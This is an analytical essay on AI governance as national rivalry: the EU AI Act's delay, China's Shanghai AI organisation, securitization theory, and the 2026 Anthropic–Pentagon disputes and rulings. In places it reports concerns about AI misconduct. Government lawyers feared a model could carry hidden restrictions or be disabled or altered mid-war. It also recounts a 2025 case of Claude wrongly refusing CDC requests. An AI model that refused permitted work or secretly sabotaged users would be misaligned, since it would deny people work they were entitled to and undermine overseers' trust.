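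Unreadiness doesn't explain the whole amendment. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission had proposed tying the delay to the readiness of standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the duties could now begin before the standards exist. The amendment also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with. Employers hardly need a technical standard to train their staff, and the preamble justifies the change partly as a way to reduce the burden on smaller companies.

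Concern about that burden is part of a wider worry about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that regulation was holding Europe back, and wanted to pause the high-risk rules. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models (general models on which developers build other products) in one year, against 15 from China and three from the EU. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) attributes the Commission's change of direction largely to fear of missing out on AI. According to Wójtowicz, the Commission had come to see obligations on European developers as both an economic and a strategic burden.

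Wójtowicz also says that the EU adopted the package under pressure from the United States and American technology companies. She cites tariff threats, European fears of losing American military protection, and a rise of more than 33% over two years in the digital industry's annual Brussels lobbying budget, to €151 million. The timing supports this only in part. Lutnick's demand came after the Commission had proposed the delay, so it might have influenced the votes of June 2026 but not the proposal. Trump announced the trade investigation after the legislators had finished. The package's contents also don't fit her claim well, since the new ban responded to sexual images made with Grok, an American company's chatbot.

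Missing standards would probably have forced some delay even without American pressure or concerns about competitiveness. Competitiveness best explains why the EU eased other duties at the same time. American pressure may have helped the package pass, but no published evidence shows how much. Of the three causes, only the missing standards have little to do with national power. A government that relaxes a rule because it fears falling behind rivals is worrying about relative gains, even if no rival has threatened it.

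Whatever the reason for the delay, it may reduce the EU's influence. Wójtowicz argues that other countries have less reason to follow a law that the EU itself keeps postponing. She expects the largest providers, nearly all of them American, to benefit most, while European companies that prepared early lose the advantage of certified compliance. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), by contrast, calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real. If that is right, the EU could recover some of its influence once the duties begin in December 2027.

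### China's offer to the developing world

China has tried to influence global rules through diplomacy more than through the pull of its market. It proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan in 2024 to help other countries build their AI abilities, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders, and describes the body as a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system.

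Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, had already interpreted the earlier proposals as a bid for influence. In their view, the country that sets the standards can strengthen its technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad. If other countries based their rules on China's, Chinese companies could export their models more easily and American companies would pay more to comply. Cheap Chinese open-weight models might also spread Chinese standards. Unlike the Brussels effect, which works through what a country buys, this would work through what it sells.

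They also object to the content of Chinese rules, which they say treat safety primarily as regime security. One safety benchmark from a government think tank has a category for "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and major national policies. A country that adopted such a test would import Chinese censorship along with any useful checks.

China gives other reasons. President Xi Jinping said the new organisation responds to calls from the Global South (the world's developing countries), according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The organisation's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres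 attended the signing and said AI should not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

The complaint behind this has merit, however China uses it. Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, but Schwab and colleagues note that none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds that frameworks such as the AI Act and the OECD's principles are gaining influence without the participation of most of the countries they may affect. Many of those countries also have less money and fewer staff to enforce such rules.

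The founding agreement, as reported, doesn't oblige members to adopt Chinese rules, and Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may be more for show than substance. Joining also doesn't commit a country to siding with China on everything. Brazil helped found the Shanghai organisation while Brazil's parliament was considering a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write multilateral rules, which suggests that they think the contest is still open.

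### Moral questions as an arena of rivalry

Bill Drexel goes further in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that the United States and China compete over the moral questions AI raises. He compares this to the Cold War, when the first satellite and the Moon landing brought no direct military or economic benefit but showed the appeal of rival political systems. A country could similarly gain or lose admiration depending on how well it handles AI's hardest moral questions.

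Drexel expects this contest in four areas: the conduct of war, the state's power over its citizens, human genetic engineering, and catastrophic risks. He rates prospects for cooperation between the two countries as negligible on state power, low on war and genetics, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. He also thinks American warnings about human extinction have backfired. Some developing countries suspect that strict safety rules would keep them from benefiting fully from AI, and China has encouraged that suspicion.

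Drexel concludes that the United States should extend its technical lead as far as possible, because a near-equal and uncooperative China would cause a race to the bottom in moral standards. This conclusion is weaker than his description, because a country racing for a lead may cut its own precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and so become less persuasive to an audience that judges it by its conduct. His low expectations of cooperation are also forecasts, which later summits and agreements can test.

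His argument implies that moral reasons have some force of their own. A government can gain prestige from a moral position only if other people think the position is right, or at least better than the rival's. Propaganda may deceive them for a time, but a state that promises fairness and then exports censorship is easy to criticize.

### Motive and merit

A rule can serve its author's interests and still be right. The European ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent might bring the EU some prestige, but those people would need protection just as much if it didn't. Guterres's point about a handful of countries isn't false just because the organisation he was praising is based in Shanghai. Judging a rule only by its author's motive would also make bad rules look good when well-meaning people wrote them.

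The reverse mistake is to treat a rule's spread as proof of its merit. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that Bradford's theory drifts from an explanation of why companies adopt European rules into a suggestion that European values deserve to prevail. Whether or not this criticism is fair, a company's decision to follow EU law to keep its European customers is not evidence that the law is good.

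Motive still matters to other countries because a rule-maker that mainly wants influence may exempt itself, enforce the rule selectively or drop it when it becomes expensive. Foreign governments can look for signs of this in the text and in later practice, for instance by checking whether the rule binds the rule-maker's own companies as strictly as foreign ones. The AI Act does fairly well on that test, since it applies to European developers too, and complaints about the burden on them helped to delay it.

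A good rule can also be unfair to the countries that have to follow it. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) calls the extension of European rules to countries like Guatemala "regulatory imperialism", because compliance could require large investments there and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. A Guatemalan official could think that the AI Act protects people well and still object that Guatemala had no say in it and must pay to comply.

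## How does an ethical question about AI become a security question?

An ethical question about AI becomes a security question when someone in authority presents it as a matter of survival and the people who have to approve the response agree. Live facial recognition in public places, for example, raises a question about privacy. If a minister convinces parliament that terrorists will strike unless the police have the technology, its use becomes a national security question, and privacy objections carry less weight.

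### Who declares the threat, and who has to believe it?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the fullest early account of this process, called securitization, in their book *Security* (1998). Buzan and Wæver later defined it as a process in which a political community comes to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object", which makes it possible to call for "urgent and exceptional measures" (quoted in Stritzel 2007).

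The theory breaks the process into parts. A *securitizing actor*, usually a political leader or senior official, declares the threat. The *referent object* is whatever the actor says is in danger. This is traditionally the state, but it can also be an economy, a culture or all of humanity. The *audience* is whoever the actor has to persuade. If they accept the claim, they allow *exceptional measures*, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the suspension of ordinary rules. In the facial recognition example, the minister is the actor, the public is the referent object, parliament is the audience and an exemption from privacy law is the measure.

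The EU had a milder version of this argument. Mügge (2023) recounts in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned most remote biometric identification by public authorities but made exceptions for law enforcement that horrified privacy advocates and members of the European Parliament. The final law kept exceptions, including one for preventing a terrorist attack.

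Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the declaration a speech act, because saying the words is itself an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with betting, making a promise and naming a ship. Until others accept the declaration, it is only a "securitizing move". In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. This recommendation was a securitizing move, which Congress was free to ignore.

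It is often hard to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) criticize the original securitization theory for leaving this vague, and note that there may be several audiences. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion but got a formal mandate from Parliament, which was enough. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. Policy change is easier to observe than belief, but it happens by degrees and for many reasons.

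### Security without an emergency

McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that securitization theory looks only at what powerful people say and when they say it. Much security policy is made without any such declaration. Balzacq and colleagues describe how later scholars, influenced by the French thinkers Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu, studied how officials make something a security matter through routine practices. Mügge's examples include searching airline passenger records and bank data for terrorists. Companies had collected these records for business reasons, and once the system was running, nobody had to declare an emergency for each new search.

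This kind of routine can arise in many parts of AI policy. Officials who review export licences for chips make security judgements every week without anyone giving a speech, and so do laboratories that test whether models can help with cyberattacks. These practices can outlast the politicians who introduced them because people's jobs and budgets depend on them.

The reverse process is desecuritization, in which an issue returns to ordinary politics and people can again bargain over it. Wæver named the idea in the 1990s in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, and warned that states may use securitization to expand their power without good reason. If facial recognition were desecuritized, governments could still address terrorism, but the police would have to justify their cameras with costs and evidence and put them to a vote, as they do for more patrol cars.

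A parliament can separate ethical questions from security questions by putting them in different laws, but if officials can move an issue from one category to the other, the separation lasts only as long as they choose not to.

### China: a threat that mobilises

China's government has used security language mainly to get people to work on AI. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied official statements and concluded that the central government was securitizing AI, or presenting it as a security issue, to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. China's long-standing anxiety about technological weakness, the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power and the growing rivalry with the United States made the message easier to believe.

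The audience here differs from the one in the facial recognition example. Beijing can fund AI without a parliament's consent, but it needs provincial officials and private firms to put effort into the plan, and an appeal to national survival may work better than another economic target. The approach has helped to convince people at home, but Zeng thinks it could backfire by pushing China towards an inward-looking techno-nationalism that damages its AI industry and its hopes of leading the field.

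According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), the success of ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, made Chinese leaders afraid of falling behind and of losing control over what people read. In the name of security, they regulated generative AI to protect domestic stability and pushed their own developers to catch up. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one side's attempt to make itself safer looks like a threat to the other.

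The security assessments that delayed Baidu's chatbot are part of this response, although many countries would treat a rule about what a chatbot may say as a matter of free speech or consumer protection.

### Europe: should military uses decide?

Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, asks whether AI's military implications are important enough that Europeans should view its regulation largely in military terms. Writing in 2022, he considered the question undecided and was mainly concerned with how much would be treated as a security matter if the answer were yes. Nuclear technology has had the same two main uses, power and weapons, for decades, but AI can recognise objects, break codes, navigate and monitor huge amounts of data, and most of these abilities have both civilian and military uses. A policy of "in case of doubt, securitize" would therefore bring a vast range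 of ordinary products under security rules.

Treating AI as a security question would also change whom the EU cooperates with. Economic regulators usually ask whether a shared rule makes trade easier for everyone. When governments think about security, they care more about whether other countries gain more than they do, and they prefer to share rules and technology with allies. In the extreme case, Mügge expects that the EU would join an American-led alliance on AI and give up most of its attempt to write distinctive rules. NATO would gain influence over questions that the Commission had handled alone.

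The effects on the EU's power would be mixed. The Commission would gain influence over member states, because trade and product rules, which it already controls, would become part of security policy. But the size of the European market would matter less relative to military strength. Europe would also lose some bargaining power abroad, since it could hardly offer access to its technology market in exchange for concessions on other issues if security considerations already determined who got access.

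Governments may find it difficult to judge how much AI technology and regulation they need for security. Mügge points out that developers always know more than officials about what AI can do, so they can sell governments technology they don't need or push for superfluous rules, as long as they give a plausible security reason.

Europe has not settled the question so far. Lingevicius, in *Tracing Military AI in the EU*, finds that the European Parliament wanted to bring military AI into EU policy while the Commission kept it out. The alliance that Mügge described has not become much closer. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) lists unpredictable American policy and European countries' positions on China among the obstacles to cooperation, and sees better prospects in older chips, where interests are more closely aligned. Concern for security can be a reason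 for more rules as well as for fewer. Csernatoni (2025) responds to the same insecurity by calling on the EU to build more of its own digital infrastructure and regulate dual-use AI, and warns that its turn towards deregulation weakens democratic oversight.

### Do governments mean the same thing by "safety"?

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) argues that the United States, the EU and China all treat AI as a security concern but use the same words while governing different things. Guo and Zhang collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a computer program to record which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 terms in each set of texts.

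The words most closely tied to "safety" were found by comparing how often two words share a window of text with how often they would by chance. If *p*(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and *p*(x,y) is the share that contain both words, the score is log₂[*p*(x,y) ÷ (*p*(x) × *p*(y))] divided by −log₂ *p*(x,y). A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10% of windows. By chance they would share 1% of windows. If they share 5%, the score is 2.32 ÷ 4.32, or about 0.54.

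| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Term with the most links** | "high risk" | "risk" | *anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| **Words closest to "safety"** | health (0.52), security (0.32) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
| **Terms at the centre of enforcement** | conformity assessment, certification bodies | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling |

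Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU certifies AI as a product, the United States manages it as an engineering system whose risks vary by sector, and China controls it as part of the social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and doubt that technical adjustments can align the three systems. If they are right, governments could agree on the wording of a safety declaration and still be promising different things.

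The American result is weak. The word "safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, against 154 in the European and 196 in the Chinese. Each appearance of a word normally falls inside 15 overlapping windows. Guo and Zhang's tables put "robustness" and "reliability" in exactly 15 windows each, which implies that each word appears only once in the American texts, close to "safety". The European link between safety and health is much better supported, since the two words share 715 windows. Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American texts partly describe a policy that no longer exists.

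The AI Act is a long statute with many procedures, while the Chinese initiative is a diplomatic statement, which probably also explains some of the difference in vocabulary. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may not match what officials do. Word counts alone can't establish their claim that the three powers aren't competing over the same thing, since two governments may mean different things by "safety" and still both want the fastest chips.

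### The institutes that dropped "safety"

Britain and the United States each renamed their AI safety institute in 2025, which makes it possible to check whether the work changed with the name. The British government created its institute in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work wouldn't change, but in the same announcement the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI with the interior ministry.

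Much of the institute's work stayed the same after its name changed. It had already tested whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems, which is a safety problem that involves no human enemy, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he told the centre to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The old institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for similar dangers in 2024. The new centre continued to test models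 under voluntary agreements with companies.

Other parts of the centre's work changed more. Lutnick asked it to examine AI from rival countries and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of the performance and security of DeepSeek's models, which also counted how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. *Wired* had reported in March that the institute had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with outside researchers and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

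Both countries kept testing for the most dangerous capabilities but dropped bias and fairness. The American government also treated rules for its own companies as a commercial burden rather than a security matter, while treating Chinese models as a possible threat. The change of government in Washington probably explains more of this than the institute's change of name, since a new administration could have given the same orders without renaming it.

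### Companies as securitizing actors

Companies have used the same language to argue against regulation. In March 2025, AI developers sent the US government suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". OpenAI also presented the freedom to train its models on copyrighted works as a matter of national security. Whether an author deserves payment when a company trains a model on their book is a question of fairness and property that had little to do with China before arguments like this one.

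In the theory's terms, the companies presented the American lead as the thing in danger, and the government was their audience. Securitizing actors typically ask for extra state powers, but these companies mostly asked the state to hold back. This makes their claim easy to doubt, since they would benefit from lighter rules whether or not China was a danger. But self-interest doesn't make the claim false, and companies sometimes use security arguments to seek stricter rules, as Anthropic did when it asked for tighter export controls.

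Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but Congress never enacted it. The same argument then succeeded with President Trump, who could act without a vote in Congress. That December he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

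### Which threats deserve the label?

Securitization theory explains how an issue comes to be accepted as a security threat, but it provides no way to determine whether the threat is real. A model that could guide a terrorist group through making a dangerous virus would be just as dangerous if no minister ever mentioned it. Conversely, Parliament approved the Iraq war largely on the basis of weapons that turned out not to exist. The theory describes that case well, but it would describe a true warning in the same way.

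Rita Floyd, a British scholar of security, tries to fill this gap in *The Morality of Security* (2019) by adapting the tradition of just war theory. She argues that securitization is justified only if it meets five conditions:

- An existential threat really exists, and is sufficiently probable.
- What it threatens is worth protecting, which Floyd judges by whether it meets basic human needs.
- The actor sincerely intends to protect it.
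- The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
- Securitization has a better chance of success than the alternatives.

She adds that the measures must aim only at the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights, and that the actor must desecuritize the issue when the threat is over.

Compulsory tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons meet most of these conditions. They address the danger directly and harm few people. They may not meet the last condition, because ordinary regulation might work equally well and make exceptional measures unnecessary. Blocking state AI laws for fear of China does worse, because some of those laws concern matters such as bias in hiring, which are far removed from the supposed threat. Floyd's sincerity condition would also apply to disputes such as the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026, where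 people disagree about whether security was the real reason.

Floyd's criteria are more useful for exposing bad arguments than for settling hard cases. Anyone applying them must estimate how probable the threat is, and experts disagree widely about the worst dangers of AI. Governments also keep some of the evidence secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the condition about the threat is met, and the other criteria depend on it.

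### Managing AI as a risk

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) proposes that governments treat AI mainly as a risk to manage and less as a threat to defeat. It builds on earlier work that distinguishes threats, risks and ordinary politics. The last column below applies the distinction to a hypothetical model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

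| Approach | What officials describe | Usual response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | An enemy or danger that will do direct harm | Exceptional measures, often secret | Seize the model under emergency powers |
| **Risk** | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Require tests before release |
| **Ordinary politics** | A problem to balance against other goods | Compromise | Weigh the cost of tests against benefits to medicine |

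Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. Biden's executive order mostly described AI as a risk. About 20% of its coded passages concerned regulation and under 2% concerned militarization. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were about 3% for regulation and nearly 11% for militarization, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The researchers suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, and that the party in power may matter too, though they call the evidence on that inconclusive. Because they selected government texts that already discussed security, risks or emerging threats, their figures don't measure how often American officials treat AI as a security question.

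Many of the scientists in the sample saw humanity, rather than a nation, as being in danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritization and think it leaves more room for cooperation, but they cite the political scientist Nathan Sears's finding that great powers tend to put their own security first. Policies adopted for national reasons can still benefit other countries. If one country makes its developers limit what models reveal about biology, or screens orders for synthetic DNA, everyone becomes a little safer. The United States and other countries gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and afterwards negotiated a treaty against such weapons.

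When governments care most about beating each other to the most powerful AI, they may take fewer precautions. In an extreme case, one government might attack another's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead. Treating AI as a risk to be managed avoids naming an enemy, which makes that kind of escalation less likely.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that risk management can make people feel permanently insecure and encourage them to watch themselves and one another. It may also be too weak for the most demanding proposals. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and aviation and drug companies accept similar duties without any talk of national survival. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably have to securitize AI before voters and companies accepted a system in which the state registers,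 monitors and controls every model above some level of capability.

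## What do two American disputes of 2026 show?

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic clashed twice over the safe use of AI. In February the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage government systems. In June, after a report of a weakness in the safeguards of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to access them. Anthropic then shut both models down for everyone.

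Both disputes began over what a model can safely do, and in both, officials responded by using powers that Congress had created to protect national security.

### Two exceptions in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the largely undisputed history. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

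Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models might one day remove that objection. On surveillance, it warned that Claude could collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address. A more capable model would probably make that gap in the law matter more.

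Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The Pentagon or one of its contractors ran the model, and Anthropic could not see what users asked it, change it after delivery or switch it off. If the Pentagon had ignored the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. If it had found out, it could have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the request general policy in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. One of its headings was "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the memorandum, Hegseth directed officials to put "any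 lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The phrase leaves the limits to Congress, the courts and the Pentagon itself, which wrote the American directive on autonomous weapons and can rewrite it. Anthropic's objection about surveillance was partly that the law had gaps, so a promise to obey the law could not fully address it.

### Essential or dangerous?

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government did not dispute the account of the meeting given by Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act,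 a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to supply what national defence needs.

Invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to the country, while the designation treated it as too risky to keep. Judge Lin took this contradiction as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. But the two threats are consistent if the Pentagon's main concern was control, rather than the sabotage risk named in the designation. It could either get Claude without conditions or make sure that no part of the military depended on Claude with conditions.

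Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

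Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, dated his four-page risk memorandum 2 March, three days after the announcement. In it he called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable or alter its model during a war. On 4 March the company received notice of the designation. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

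The effects spread beyond the armed forces. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal housing finance agency stopped using Claude or suspended access to it. More than a hundred corporate customers wrote to Anthropic with their worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it might lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

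### The Pentagon's best argument

The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to restrict lawful uses of its product. Officers plan and train around their tools, so they need to know beforehand that the tools will be available. This argument does not depend on believing that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon.

Suppose a hundred drones attack a base, too many for operators to approve each shot, and the crews of some of the drones' launch vehicles are within range. The commander has seconds to decide whether firing back automatically counts as lethal autonomous warfare. If the contract bans such warfare, the supplier may also have a view. Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception. Such a call could only have given the Pentagon more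 freedom than the ban alone, but the need to make it shows why officers disliked the ban.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with a software contractor, the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the government did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Still, a general might reasonably worry about what a supplier with strong moral views would do in a less popular war.

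The argument also has a democratic version, which is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses, because the armed forces then can't be certain what they have bought.

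Government lawyers also told Judge Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them, as Fortune (2026) reported. Parloff, who followed the hearing for the legal publication Lawfare, reported that the government feared Anthropic might build in restrictions without disclosing them. Something slightly similar had happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The agency did not accuse the company of malice, but a refusal in battle could lead to deaths.

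The arguments from planning and democracy are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. They do less to justify stopping defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. The democratic argument is also weaker than it seems, because the authority to decide how an army fights does not entitle elected officials to a particular company's product on whatever terms they like. The Defense Production Act might have given them that entitlement, but Hegseth did not use it.

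The opacity of AI models is a serious problem, but it affects every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. A company that accepted "any lawful use" could also hide something in its model. By its own account, the government distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers because it did not trust the company. But a buyer can plan around limits that are written into a contract, so writing them there is an odd reason to trust a supplier less.

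The Pentagon also said it had no interest in using AI for either banned purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the clause would have barely changed what the military did in the short run. A buyer may still object to a promise it expects to keep, because its plans could change and other suppliers could ask for similar promises. Judge Lin described the dispute in much this way in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March. Anthropic said Claude was not ready for the two uses, and the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

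### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. One is section 3252 of the military code, which covers purchases for sensitive national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

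| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| **Decision** | 27 August, by one judge | 25 September, by two votes to one |
| **Who might do the sabotage, under the law** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **View of the Pentagon's evidence** | "Slim" | "Ample support" |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The California case turned largely on the First Amendment's protection of speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have. The court therefore has to ask what would have happened if one of the motives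 had been absent, a causal question much like the one about AI ethics and national power.

The government replied that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It said the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and had not been punished until it rejected the new contract term. Judge Lin was not persuaded. The two bans had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared it for secret work, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

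The point about the two years is less conclusive than it looks, because Hegseth's January memorandum had changed the policy and a clause that was acceptable in 2025 no longer was. Michael also wrote that the risk had risen when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, which is a complaint about control rather than publicity. But Judge Lin's reasoning on the wider bans is hard to rebut, because a new contracting policy explains why the Pentagon wouldn't sign, but not why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails.

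She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before harming its business and reputation, and that the Pentagon had broken section 3252. Lawfare traces that law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. Congress wrote it to counter covert sabotage, and it does not authorise a boycott by all defence contractors. The Pentagon had to consider milder measures first, and its records did not mention any. The government won on some claims, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

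The appeals judges were more deferential from the start. On 8 April they declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act (order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed one company's possible financial losses against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. When the court heard the case in May, two Trump appointees, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that unpredictable models and a distrusted supplier might pose enough risk to justify the designation. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

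Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's central finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk that the Act covers. The majority also held that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, so the two courts disagreed about more than the wording of two laws.

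Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and had seen no evidence of malice by Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her dissent as arguing that the company did fall within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", because the argument as summarised would have supported the majority.

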